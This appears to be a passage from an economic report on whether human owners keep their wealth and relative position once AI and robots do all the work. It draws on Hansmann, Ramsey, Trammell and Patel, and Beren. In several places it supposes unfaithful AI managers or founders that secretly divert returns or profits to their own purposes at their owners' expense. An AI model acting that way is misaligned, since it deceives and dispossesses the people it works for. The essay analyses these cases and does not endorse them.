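A change of shareholders often changes a firm's costs, contrary to step 2 of the argument, and much of the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's work explains why. In *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006), he defines owners as those who hold both the right to control the firm and the right to its net earnings. These rights usually belong to one of the groups that already deal with the firm, such as its investors, workers, suppliers or customers. Which group owns the firm depends on the *costs of contracting*, which fall on groups that deal with it from outside, and the *costs of ownership*, which fall on the group that owns it.

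Eric Orts's review of *The Ownership of Enterprise*, Hansmann's 1996 book setting out the theory, gives examples of both. Farmers who had to sell to a cartel of grain buyers set up their own grain elevators. Others formed cooperatives to buy feed and fertiliser because they couldn't judge the quality of what dealers sold them. But owners have to control the managers, reach decisions together and bear the risk of losses, and these costs can outweigh what ownership saves them. Hansmann therefore regards investor ownership as one solution among several, and as dependent on technology, law and culture.

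The trade-off is easy to write down. For each group, let *C* be the yearly cost of dealing with the firm as an outsider, and *O* the yearly cost of owning it. If one group owns the firm, the total cost is that group's *O* plus the *C* of every other group. The total is lowest when the owner is the group with the lowest value of

*O* − *C*

Suppose ten shops depend on the delivery firm. As outside customers, they spend €30,000 a year protecting themselves against overcharging, for instance by keeping a spare van. As owners, they would not need this protection, but they would lose €12,000 a year arguing about whose parcels go first. Ownership by investors would cost €5,000 a year, and dealing with them as outside lenders would cost €10,000. The cost of owning minus the cost of dealing as an outsider, *O* − *C*, is therefore −€18,000 for the shops and −€5,000 for the investors. With the same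 vans and manager, the total cost is €13,000 a year lower if the shops own the firm than if the investors do.

Firms with identical machines can have different costs because they have different owners. New technology can also change which owners have the advantage. Policyholders used to own many life insurers because contracts lasting decades were hard to price fairly, and policyholders who were overcharged got the surplus back as owners. Better actuarial science and changes in regulation later made it practical for investors to own life insurers.

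An AI owner would have an advantage over the forty retired people only if its costs of ownership were lower, perhaps because it supervised the manager better. Suppose the AI manager wastes €20,000 a year, or 2% of the firm's capital, and an AI owner would notice this but the retired people would not. They could pay a separate AI system €1,000 a year to look for waste. If that system finds all the waste, their disadvantage shrinks to 0.1% of capital a year, and at that rate an AI-owned rival would take 4,600 years to grow from 1% of the market to half.

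Agreeing on a merger might take forty people a month, but they could delegate that too. Risk is harder to delegate. Someone who lives on the dividends may reject an investment that pays well on average but could wipe out a year's income. An owner with no rent to pay can accept it, as can people with shares in many companies, so this disadvantage falls mainly on owners who have little.

Hansmann's theory makes the argument for human owners less certain but doesn't overturn it. The competing owners in his theory are groups of people, and people also run the forms without owners, such as nonprofits. None of the costs he lists arises merely because an owner is human. Anyone who expects AI owners to outcompete human owners has to identify a cost that human owners cause and cannot remove by paying for a machine.

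### What the argument needs

The dispatcher would lose the job no matter how well the law protected property. Owners can keep their wealth, and their place relative to other owners, only if five conditions hold.

1. *Owners reinvest enough.* If the retired shareholders take half the €100,000 out of their firm each year and the AI owner takes nothing, the first firm grows at 5% a year and the second at 10%. An AI owner that spent half its profits would fall behind in the same way, but only people have to eat. Each of the forty owns €25,000 of the firm, which yields €2,500 a year. Someone who has lost a wage cannot live on that, so they may have to sell the shares.

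2. *Owners have access to new wealth.* The two delivery firms start with equal capital and keep pace from then on. But if a newcomer with better vans takes the whole market, the old shares become worthless, however frugal the people who held them. Owners as a group then keep up only if they can buy into the newcomer on reasonable terms, and Davidson and Kulveit disagree about how easy that would be.

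3. *There are no rival non-human owners.* Competition does not favour an AI owner over a person who saves as much and manages as little. But once the law lets machines or ownerless organisations keep what they earn, human owners can lose ground through any difference in saving or luck. Davidson is uneasy about companies made up entirely of AI that could own property and lobby governments, and he would want a person to be the ultimate owner unless there were strong evidence that the AI was faithful.

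4. *Delegates are faithful.* Suppose a faithful AI manager earns 8% a year, and an unfaithful one earns 20% but diverts half of it to purposes of its own. The owner receives 8% from the first and 10% from the second, so an owner who cares only about keeping up with other owners will choose the second. If everyone does, people keep their places relative to one another while a growing part of the economy serves the machines. Davidson describes an extreme case in which the AI systems people need in order to compete divert more than 99% of the value, though he doubts that things would go that far.

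5. *A state enforces the owners' claims.* A share is worth something only if courts and police will act on it. In the discussion below Davidson's notes, Kulveit argued that the state would have to bear more weight once people depended on property and taxes for their income. Davidson replied that property rights already depend on the state completely. But wage-earners have something to fall back on if the state stops protecting their shares, because an employer still needs their work and has to pay for it. People who live only on dividends would have nothing left to bargain with.

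## How saving and returns decide whose wealth grows

Competition may have no reason to remove an idle owner, but one idle owner can still outgrow another. If a fortune earns a yearly return *r* and its owner spends a fraction *c* of it each year, it grows at the rate

*r* − *c*

plus whatever the owner saves from wages. The log-odds formula for market shares works for shares of wealth too. If two owners without wages both earn 6%, and one spends 1% of her wealth a year while the other spends 3%, she needs 4.6/0.02, or 230, years to get from half of their combined wealth to 99%.

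This formula doesn't include either owner's skill as a dispatcher or manager. Skill at work has made people richer because employers paid for it and people could save part of their pay. Once nobody pays for it, which owners gain wealth relative to others depends only on how much they spend and what their investments earn.

### Ramsey's conjecture

In 1928, Frank Ramsey conjectured that differences in patience alone would eventually split society into people who own all the capital and people who own none. Robert Becker worked this out in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) for a simple economy where each household has a fixed *discount rate*, the yearly return it needs before it will put off spending. A household with a rate of 3% saves while its capital earns more than 3% and spends down its capital when the return is lower.

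Suppose three families have discount rates of 3%, 4% and 5%, and capital earns 8%. All three save. But each additional piece of capital, such as a van, is a little less useful than the one before, so the return falls as capital accumulates. Once the return drops below 5%, the third family starts to sell its shares, and below 4% the second does too. The first family keeps buying until the return reaches 3%, and by then it owns all the capital.

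The result needs several assumptions. Returns must fall as capital accumulates, and families' patience must never change. Families must care about their descendants as they do about themselves, since the process can take generations. They must also know the future. Finally, they must be unable to borrow against later wages, so the impatient families' wealth stops falling at zero. Mitra and Sorger proved in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that, in a similar economy, the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time, wherever the economy starts.

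The families without capital in Becker's economy still live on their wages. If machines take over the work, the same process leaves them with no income.

Automation may also stop returns from falling, because robots can build and operate other robots. Economists call an economy an *AK economy* if its output is proportional to its capital. The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that, at a constant return, households divide into those whose wealth grows without limit and those whose wealth shrinks towards zero or subsistence. Several families can then keep growing richer for ever, though at different speeds.

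The most patient family may not be the fastest. In standard models of this kind, a family's wealth grows at the rate

*b*(*r* − *d*)

where *d* is its discount rate and *b* measures how readily it accepts a lower standard of living now for a higher one later. Let one family have a *d* of 2% and a *b* of 0.5, and another a *d* of 5% and a *b* of 1. At a return of 6%, the first grows at 2% a year and the second at 1%. At a return of 30%, the first grows at 14% and the second at 25%. The first family expects to be very rich and dislikes living modestly until then, so it spends 16% of its wealth each year, against 5% for the second. Nakamura (2014), in *On Ramsey's conjecture with AK technology*, showed that even the least patient household can end up with almost all the capital in this way.

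Other assumptions also change who ends up owning the capital. *A note on Ramsey's conjecture with AK technology* (Tsukahara, 2016) finds that the least patient household could own everything if people enjoy wealth for its own sake and capital is not very productive. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin) adds newcomers who keep arriving without any wealth, and finds that less patient households can then keep some capital too. In all these models, saving behaviour decides who owns the capital in the long run, but the most patient household doesn't always end up with all of it.

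### When accurate beliefs pay

Owners also earn different returns, because some judge the future better. In 1992, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied investors who all save the same fraction of their wealth. They found that those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth at the next date, a strategy investors call the *Kelly rule*, eventually own everything.

Imagine that six years in ten are dry and four bring floods. A euro invested in vans becomes two euros in a dry year and nothing in a flood, and a euro invested in boats does the reverse. An investor who follows the Kelly rule puts 60% into vans and 40% into boats, and her wealth grows by about 2% a year in the long run. Someone who believes that eight years in ten are dry, and invests 80% in vans, loses about 8% a year. Someone who knows the true odds and puts all her money into vans has the highest expected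 return, but she loses everything in the first flood.

An investor with accurate beliefs can therefore still lose ground to one with inaccurate beliefs. An investor who knows the odds but cautiously splits his money in half never gains or loses anything. A rival who wrongly believes that 55% of years are dry, and invests accordingly, grows his wealth by 1.5% a year, so his share of their combined wealth rises. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) says of the 1992 result that poor forecasters need not disappear if nobody follows the Kelly rule.

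Sandroni then let investors choose how much to save, and gave them all the same discount rate. In his model, accurate forecasters prosper and the others are driven out of the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, also allowed discount rates to differ. They assumed *complete markets*, in which people can insure against or bet on every possible event, and total output that stays within fixed limits. Whether an investor survives then depends only on patience and beliefs. Taste for risk does not affect survival, because each investor buys more consumption for the futures he thinks likely and the dates he cares about, and over many years beliefs and patience outweigh everything else.

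In the simplest case, where each year's weather is independent of the last, a wrong belief harms an owner in the same way as being less patient. If the true chance of a dry year is 60%, believing it is 80% does as much damage as a discount rate 10.5 percentage points higher. Believing it is 55% does only as much damage as a rate half a point higher. So an owner who is slightly wrong about the weather but saves more can outlast a well-informed owner who saves less.

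But Blume and Easley show that these results can fail in incomplete markets, where tastes for risk matter again. Real markets are incomplete. Nobody can insure a whole career against automation, for example, and most people can't buy shares in private firms. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) also gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems about who must disappear.

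Human owners could hire AI to forecast for them, just as they could hire it to monitor their managers. If an AI owner and a person buy the same advice, they will have much the same beliefs. The remaining differences are in how much risk they take and how much they spend, and a person has to spend at least something.

### The cost of human spending

Suppose a family and a rival each own €1 million and earn the same return *g*. The rival, whoever or whatever it is, spends nothing. If the family spends 2% of its current wealth every year, its wealth relative to the rival's after *t* years is

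e^(−0.02*t*)

After 50 years that is 37%, and after 200 years it is 2%. The return cancels out, so the family falls behind at the same rate whether the economy grows quickly or slowly.

Now let the family spend a fixed €20,000 a year, which is 2% of its *initial* wealth. With *C* for the yearly sum and *W* for the initial wealth, the family's wealth relative to the rival's is

1 − (*C*/*gW*)(1 − e^(−*gt*))

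which approaches 1 − *C*/(*gW*) in the long run. At a growth rate of 30%, the family ends up with 93% of what the rival has. At 5% it ends up with 60%.

The reason is clearest if the family pays its expenses from a separate fund. At a return of 30%, a fund of €66,667 pays €20,000 a year forever, and the remaining €933,333 grows as fast as the rival's fortune. At 5%, the fund has to hold €400,000. A fixed expense is therefore equivalent to a single payment at the start, which is smaller when returns are higher, while an expense proportional to wealth permanently lowers the growth rate.

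People don't eat in proportion to their wealth, but rich people do buy larger houses, works of art and seats in parliament, and a family can have more children, each of whom needs a living. If spending starts at *C* and grows at a rate *n* below *g*, the long-run ratio of the family's wealth to its rival's is 1 − *C*/((*g* − *n*)*W*). For the family in the example, with spending that rises by 3% a year, this ratio is about 93% at a growth rate of 30% and zero at a growth rate of 5%.

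Whose wealth grows also depends on how much people own at the start. If one of the forty retired shareholders needs €20,000 a year and has no other income, her €25,000 in the delivery firm lasts about sixteen months at a return of 10%. To live on her shares indefinitely, she would need a return above 80%.

### Christiano and Critch on the price of human values

In the 2021 exchange about the "production web", Paul Christiano anticipated the objection that competition must drive saving to 100%, because anyone who saves less falls behind. He replied that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, "even over cosmological time". He relied on an argument Carl Shulman had published on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012).

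Shulman imagined two civilisations that start colonising the universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand. Both send out self-copying probes. The Eudaimonians' probes also carry instructions to create good lives later, which might add a billionth to their data and slow them by perhaps a trillionth. When the Locusts had covered ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. The Eudaimonians can therefore expand almost as fast as the Locusts, and spend their resources on welfare once they have claimed everything within reach.

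Shulman's argument holds only if the race ends. In an infinite universe, even a tiny handicap would eventually be decisive, but the expansion of space puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. He also assumes that the probes keep their original goals, which he thinks error-correcting codes can ensure. The economist Robin Hanson agreed in a comment below the post, provided the colonisers are patient enough to first compete as hard as everyone else, which takes "a lot of foresight and self-control".

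Critch accepted that supporting humans takes almost no resources in the long run. He disagreed about the early part of a race among many powerful AI systems, when he expected organisations that care only about power to quickly outcompete the others.

Shulman's colonisers can keep *C* close to zero until the race is over, but people alive today can't put off eating. Suppose, in round figures, that the world's capital is worth €500 trillion and that eight billion people have to live on it. At €2,500 each, they spend 4% of it in the first year. At €10,000 each, closer to the present average, they spend 16%. If these sums stay fixed, the formula for fixed spending gives human owners the following share of what an equally rich rival without expenses would have.

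| Growth rate | Spending 2% of initial wealth | Spending 4% | Spending 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 20% | nothing |
| 10% | 80% | 60% | nothing |
| 30% | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| 100% | 98% | 96% | 84% |

Critch is right that the loss comes early and is not always tiny. But where growth is fast, the gap soon stops widening, and owners with 87% of a rival's wealth can still compete. A gap of this size would be fatal only if an early lead were decisive in some other way, for example if the leader seized resources that nobody can produce more of, or won a war. Christiano named insecure property rights and war between blocs with different savings rates as the most likely ways for such competition to do harm.

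Critch's argument is stronger if disregard for human values raises the growth rate. A firm that skips safety checks or ignores pollution may grow at 33% a year instead of 30%. After 50 years, its more careful rival would have only 22% as much. So although feeding people is cheap, protecting everything else they care about may not be. Nobody in the exchange estimated how large the difference in growth would be.

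### Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*

So far this report has treated human owners as one family facing one rival. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how wealth would be distributed among people if machines could do all the work. They took up the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns.

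They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them, and hands gain value when there are plenty of hammers. When the rich accumulated capital, they therefore lowered its return and raised other people's wages. How strong this correction is depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written *σ*, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when labour becomes relatively more expensive. If *σ* is constant, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to

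(capital per worker)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)

If capital starts with 40% of income and *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, doubling capital per worker lowers capital's share to 25%. If *σ* is 2, doubling it raises the share to 49%, and multiplying it by a hundred raises the share to 87%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They expect sufficiently capable AI and robots to change this, so that more capital no longer raises wages.

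The distribution of income would then follow the distribution of capital, which is far less equal. Economists measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The highest figure on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think income inequality might settle at a level such as 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

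Wealth inequality could then keep rising, because some people will save more than others and large investors can buy into fast-growing private firms that small ones can't. Trammell and Patel conclude that the world will belong to those who start out richest, save most, invest roughly by the Kelly rule, and find ways to bind themselves and their heirs to do the same. The models of Becker and of Blume and Easley suggest a similar outcome, but starting wealth also matters here because nobody can catch up by working.

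### Albrecht's and Thompson's objections

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that easier substitution of capital for labor would raise capital's share of income, but not that the share must rise to 100%. He points out that people stop adding to the capital stock once its return no longer covers *depreciation*, the value that machines lose each year, plus the reward savers want for waiting. Rapid progress raises depreciation by making machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3%, it must earn 33% a year before depreciation for people to keep adding more, however much there already is. If the return ever falls below that level, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

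This is a sound objection to the claim that labour's share falls to exactly zero, but a weaker one to the forecast of inequality. Albrecht assumes that all savers are equally impatient. If some are more patient than others, his economy becomes much like Becker's, in which the most patient household ends up with the capital. Everyone else would share the remaining 20% or 30% of income as wages, which could still be a comfortable living in a much richer economy. Trammell and Patel likewise added in January 2026 that wages might be very high even under what they call full automation.

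Albrecht also disputes their remedy, a progressive worldwide tax on capital. If savers insist on 5% after tax, capital has to earn 6.25% before tax when returns are taxed at 20%. Investors then build fewer machines, and wages fall because each worker has less equipment. This argument matters as long as most people live on wages. Once few people do, lower wages would do little harm, though the tax would still slow growth.

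In January 2026, the technology writer Ben Thompson raised different doubts in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He argues that if robots can make everything, everyone can have everything, and it hardly matters who owns the robots. But a robot that can bake bread for everybody will do so only if its owner wants it to or somebody pays. Zvi's *Dos Capital* likewise argues that people without capital would have to rely on redistribution or charity to survive, but adds that in so rich a world a very small tax would keep them all in comfort.

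Thompson also expects people to keep paying other people to be podcasters, artists or lovers. He points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later, while new and better-paid work appeared. If he is right, people will still earn wages they can save from. But the owners of capital would have the most money to spend on human company, and the size of this market depends on how much of their income they would rather spend on people than on machines. Thompson doesn't estimate that share, and neither do Trammell and Patel.

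### When people own everything and most people own nothing

Even if humans kept all that they own after full automation, their ownership could still do little for most people. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households held 54% of the listed shares that households owned, the next 9% held 39%, the next 40% held 6%, and the poorer half held 1%.

In a village of a hundred people who owned all the local firms in these proportions and lived on a total payout of €10 million a year, one villager would receive €5.4 million. The nine next richest would get about €433,000 each, and the forty after them €15,000 each. The other fifty would average €2,000, and many of them would get nothing, since 42% of Americans held no shares in 2022. People would own every share, so no machine would have displaced them as owners, but half the villagers couldn't pay for food.

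Growth would help some of them. If payouts grow tenfold and share ownership doesn't change, the poorer half receives €20,000 each on average, but anyone who starts with no shares still has none. A house is a poor substitute for shares, although housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel observe that an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computers, so its owner would gain little from the boom.

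Until now, people who started with nothing could buy capital out of their wages. A driver who earns €40,000 a year, saves a tenth of it and gets a return of 5% has about €483,000 after forty years. Without the wage, the driver would have nothing to invest, whatever the rate of return, and a person who spent an inheritance could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect the same to happen between countries, because poor countries have caught up mainly by combining imported machines with underused labour. Once labour adds little, a country's relative income would depend mostly on the capital it had at the start.

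A basic income could replace wages as a source of savings. In the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, Scott Alexander imagines a payment of $50,000 a year in an economy where investments grow a thousandfold annually. Anyone who invested half of the first payment would have $25 million after one year. Even at ordinary returns, people who saved part of a regular payment could acquire shares again. But somebody has to pay for it, and people who own nothing and whose work nobody needs can get it only through the owners' generosity or their own votes.

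## How owners can miss the wealth that new firms create

An owner can reinvest all her returns and still fall behind if the growth is in firms she doesn't own shares in. This would happen to the forty retired shareholders if a newcomer took all their firm's customers.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren expects something like this to happen to humanity as a whole. He assumes a slow and peaceful transition that starts with people owning all the capital, and he still expects their share of it to shrink towards zero. Four of his arguments concern title. (A fifth, that investors have little power over the managers of their own firms, concerns control.)

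### Capital changes form

Beren writes that capital was mostly farmland before the Industrial Revolution. Factories, canals and railways then earned far more than land did, and people who had started with little overtook the landowners. He expects AI to bring new forms of capital, such as computing power, AI systems themselves and others nobody can predict. Owning most of today's capital may even be a disadvantage, because moving out of it costs money and the new kinds are hard to judge.

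A single owner can sell old capital, such as vans, but if humans own all of it, they have nobody outside the group to sell it to. They can only stop replacing the vans and invest the income from them in something new, and they have to do so before the vans stop earning.

An *index fund* buys shares in every company on a list, so its holders don't have to guess which ones will do well. Beren argues that they can still miss most of the growth in an economic revolution, because it goes to new companies and the lists contain established ones. Trammell and Patel write that even in ordinary times, a significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand very quickly, largely by taking customers from older ones. These firms are typically still private while they are growing this fast.

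Missing a few firms can greatly reduce an owner's returns. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder examined about 25,000 American companies whose shares traded between 1926 and 2016. The best-performing 4% accounted for the market's entire net gain over Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. Someone who picked ten of these companies at random had a 66% chance (0.96^10) of picking none of the top 4%, and someone who picked fifty had a 13% chance.

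A fund that held every listed company would have owned all the winners. Bessembinder's finding is therefore a good reason to buy an index fund, provided the winners list their shares early enough. If they stay private, an investor can own the whole stock market and still miss the firms that create the most wealth.

Using Federal Reserve data on companies outside finance, Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. The usual explanation is the growing importance of *intangibles*, such as unpublished technology. Outsiders find a secret method harder to value than a depot, and a firm that published its method to reassure them would give it away. Small investors therefore offer less for such a firm than large ones, who can pay experts to examine it. Extreme inequality might strengthen the trend, because if a few people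 held nearly all the wealth, a firm would gain little by selling shares to everyone else.

### What the better informed can keep

Beren's third argument is about bargaining. Suppose a field earns a tenant farmer €1,000 a year beyond his living costs. The landowner knows what fields yield, so he sets the rent at €1,000 and the farmer never saves anything. Then an industrialist asks to rent the field for a mill that would earn her €20,000 a year. The landowner knows nothing about mills, so he asks for €2,000 a year. Even if he knew what the mill would earn, a neighbour with a similar field could undercut him. The industrialist keeps €18,000 a year and soon builds a second mill.

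To prevent this, the owners of capital would have to act as a single seller and also know what each customer could pay. Suppose a cartel owns ten fields, each worth €1,000 a year in farm rent, and ten industrialists value a field at €2,000, €4,000 and so on up to €20,000. The cartel can't tell them apart, so it must charge them all the same rent. It earns the most by charging €12,000. Five industrialists accept, and they keep €20,000 of the €80,000 their mills earn. So even a perfect monopoly over land would fail to capture a quarter of the mills' earnings.

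In Beren's forecast, independent AI agents take the industrialists' place. They understand the new economy better than the people who finance them, and they reinvest what they keep. The forecast depends on AI systems being able to hold property and work for themselves. If the industrialist acted faithfully on the landowner's behalf, she would hand over the whole €20,000.

### How small leaks compound

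Let *q* be the leakage, the part of new wealth that existing owners miss. Beren imagines growth in rounds. If newcomers capture 1% of the value in each round, they own 1% after the first, and from then on the original owners have a smaller base to start from. After *n* rounds, the original owners' share is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If the owners of existing capital lose 1% of their share each round, their share halves in about 69 rounds. If they lose 10%, it halves in about 7. Beren thinks they probably get less than half of new value even today, in which case their share would more than halve in a single round. Faster growth also makes the rounds shorter.

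But how much growth is a round? The formula is exact if each round replaces all the old capital, as when the newcomer's vans make the delivery firm's vans worthless. If old capital keeps its value, newcomers take a share only of what is added. Whenever total wealth grows by 1%, the original owners' wealth then grows by (1 − *q*)%. By the time total wealth has grown by a factor *M*, their share is

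*M*^(−*q*)

| Growth in total wealth | Leakage of 1% | Leakage of 10% | Leakage of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 98% | 79% | 32% |
| 1,000-fold | 93% | 50% | 3% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 87% | 25% | 0.1% |

At a leakage of 10%, the original owners' share falls to half after the economy grows about a thousandfold, which takes 234 years at 3% a year and 26 years at 30%. By then, though, they would be about 500 times as rich as when they started. Beren likewise expects living standards to rise for people with capital even as their share of the economy falls.

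A leakage of 1% is a much smaller threat than his example suggests. If old capital keeps its value, total wealth has to grow by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, before the original owners lose half their share. If new firms wipe out all the old capital every ten years, losing half still takes nearly 700 years. Real economies lie between these cases, since new firms ruin some old ones and leave others intact. So the argument depends on leakage being large, and on who receives the leaked wealth.

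If the newcomers are all machines, the human share of wealth falls towards zero. But if people receive nine tenths of the leakage, meaning the wealth that escapes existing owners in each round, and machines receive one tenth, the human share falls towards 90% and no further. In the long run, wealth is divided between people and machines in the same proportions as the leakage.

### The landed aristocracy

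Beren's main historical example is the landowning aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics, but within one or two centuries they were at best a minor force. Their decline involved violence in many countries but was peaceful in Britain, so Britain is the better test of what economic change alone can do.

Thomas Piketty estimates in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that farmland fell from more than half of Britain's national wealth in 1700 to less than a tenth by 1910. But more than half of the richest people in Britain were landowners until about 1880, a century after James Watt's steam engine came into use. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found this in *Men of Property* (1981), using probate records and surveys of landed income. The large business fortunes also came more often from commerce and finance than from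 factories.

Some aristocrats invested in the new forms of capital. The Duke of Bridgewater had coal under his estate, built a canal in the 1760s to carry it to Manchester, and became enormously rich. Others owned fields that London later spread over, and collected the rents. Landowners' worst losses came after 1870, when railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Britain and farm rents fell. From 1894, a tax passed by Parliament also took a growing part of large estates when their owners died. The aristocracy's decline therefore had causes besides the rise of industrialists.

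The people who overtook the landowners included Richard Arkwright, a tailor's son and former barber who made one of the great fortunes of the age from cotton spinning. All the wealth that the landowners missed went to other humans like him, so the case is an example of turnover among human owners and only weak evidence about whether human ownership could end. For human ownership to end, AI systems would have to own the firms and keep the profits, as Arkwright did with his mills. If every engineer and mill manager in Britain had worked solely to enrich a landowner, the aristocracy might have come through the Industrial Revolution richer than ever.

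### Can AI invest on people's behalf?

In the 2025 discussion below Davidson's notes, Kulveit relied on Beren's argument to say that people couldn't count on index funds to give them their share of an economy during radical technological change. Davidson answered that they wouldn't have to, because AI systems could choose investments for them, much as *venture capital* firms, which buy into young private companies, do for their clients today. He thought this would fail only if the AI systems were egregiously unfaithful.

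David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even with an AI adviser. American rules largely reserve private share sales for *accredited investors*, such as people who earn more than $200,000 a year or own more than a million dollars besides their home. Duvenaud suggested that this exclusion was an unintended side effect of consumer protection laws and of rules that discourage companies from going public.

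Another participant replied that the same barriers restrict AI systems at least as much, since a person can become an accredited investor much more easily than a machine can. Duvenaud agreed that most AI systems would also be shut out, but he thought those inside a successful new company could copy themselves and quickly build on their advantage. His critics did not see why these systems would grow faster than people with the same access and their own AI advisers. They thought the barriers would concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest.

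The critics have the stronger argument about competition between people and machines. But Duvenaud's point still holds for most individuals, because a faithful adviser is little help to someone who is not allowed to buy the shares it recommends.

### What the public can buy

Two of the three companies Duvenaud named have since gone public. xAI did so in June 2026 as part of the rocket company SpaceX (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Feeding the Geese Again*). Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first sale of shares (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). OpenAI was still private at the start of December and had delayed its IPO to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Anyone with a brokerage account has long been able to buy shares in Google's parent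 company and Meta, which also develop leading models.

Index funds now add large newcomers quickly. Companies used to need three full months of trading to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Since May 2026, the biggest can join after fifteen trading days, as MoneySense's *When will Anthropic be added to index ETFs?* (2026) explains. SpaceX joined less than four weeks after it listed. Anthropic's entry was set for 21 December, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026) cites a forecast that it would create more than $12 billion of demand for the shares. Many savers will therefore own a little of Anthropic without having decided to.

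Public buyers arrive late, however. Investors valued Anthropic at $4.5 billion in 2023, $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules* (2026). At the listing price, it was worth about $1.5 trillion, more than 300 times its 2023 value. Early investors gained less than that because the company kept issuing new shares. For its value to multiply that much again, Anthropic would have to be worth $500 trillion, about as much as all the world's capital in the earlier example.

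Even buying at the listing price was hard for ordinary savers. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for them. That comes to about $16 billion, or roughly 1% of the company. Savers with broad index funds already had an indirect stake before the listing, because nearly all of those funds hold Amazon and Google, which together own about 28% of Anthropic.

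Many professionals missed the growth too. The venture capital firm Sequoia turned Anthropic down at lower valuations and first invested in early 2026, at $380 billion. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold its stake in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion in 2024. The same shares would have been worth roughly $37 billion at the listing price, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic's $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever* (2026). So Beren is right that even experts struggle to see where new value will appear. For the same reason, a saver with access to every private AI company in 2023 would have bought many failures along with Anthropic, so Anthropic's success alone exaggerates what the public missed.

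Beren also expects new firms to grow out of their own profits, so that founders keep most of the shares and outside investors get little. Anthropic hardly fits this description, since it is unprofitable and has committed to spending some $900 billion on computing power and data centres, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* (2026) reports. Its seven founders each hold a little over $20 billion in shares, together about a tenth of the company. An industry that needs so much money has to take on outside owners, though a small firm that rents AI from Anthropic may not need to.

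Cameron estimates that the employees' options and other shares were worth nearly $250 billion at the listing price, or about 16% of the company. The employees, all of them human, received this stake for their work, regardless of what they already owned, so it counts as leakage from existing capital.

### Rudolf's frozen fortunes

In late 2024, the essayist L Rudolf L predicted that this kind of leakage would end. He argues that it has been surprisingly hard to buy talent with money. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, and for most of its history Blue Origin had much more money, but SpaceX has been far more successful. Exceptionally good people are rare, rich people often can't identify them, and many of them care more about their own project than about the pay. Employers and investors therefore have to give them a generous share of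 the proceeds.

AI would change this because anyone who can pay for the computing power could run copies of the best AI researcher. A venture capital fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without finding a single human founder. Nobody could repeat Arkwright's rise, because the landowner could build the mill without him. Rudolf concludes that whoever holds a lot of capital when AI replaces human labour will keep their advantage permanently, and that a person's position in society will depend on what an ancestor did or owned before then.

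Trammell and Patel similarly argue that the fortunes of founders and early employees have made incomes less equal within each generation, but have also kept the biggest investors of the past from collecting all the new wealth. In their view, this turnover among the wealthy ends once entrepreneurs are themselves capital that people own and bequeath.

Beren and Rudolf make opposite predictions about leakage. Beren expects AI agents to know more than their investors and to profit from it, while Rudolf expects AI to make talent so plentiful that no one has to pay for it. Which of them is right depends mainly on whether the AI works for the fund or for itself. Leakage falls if an AI founder faithfully uses all its knowledge for the fund, but a founder that works for itself keeps more of the gain the further ahead of its investors it is.

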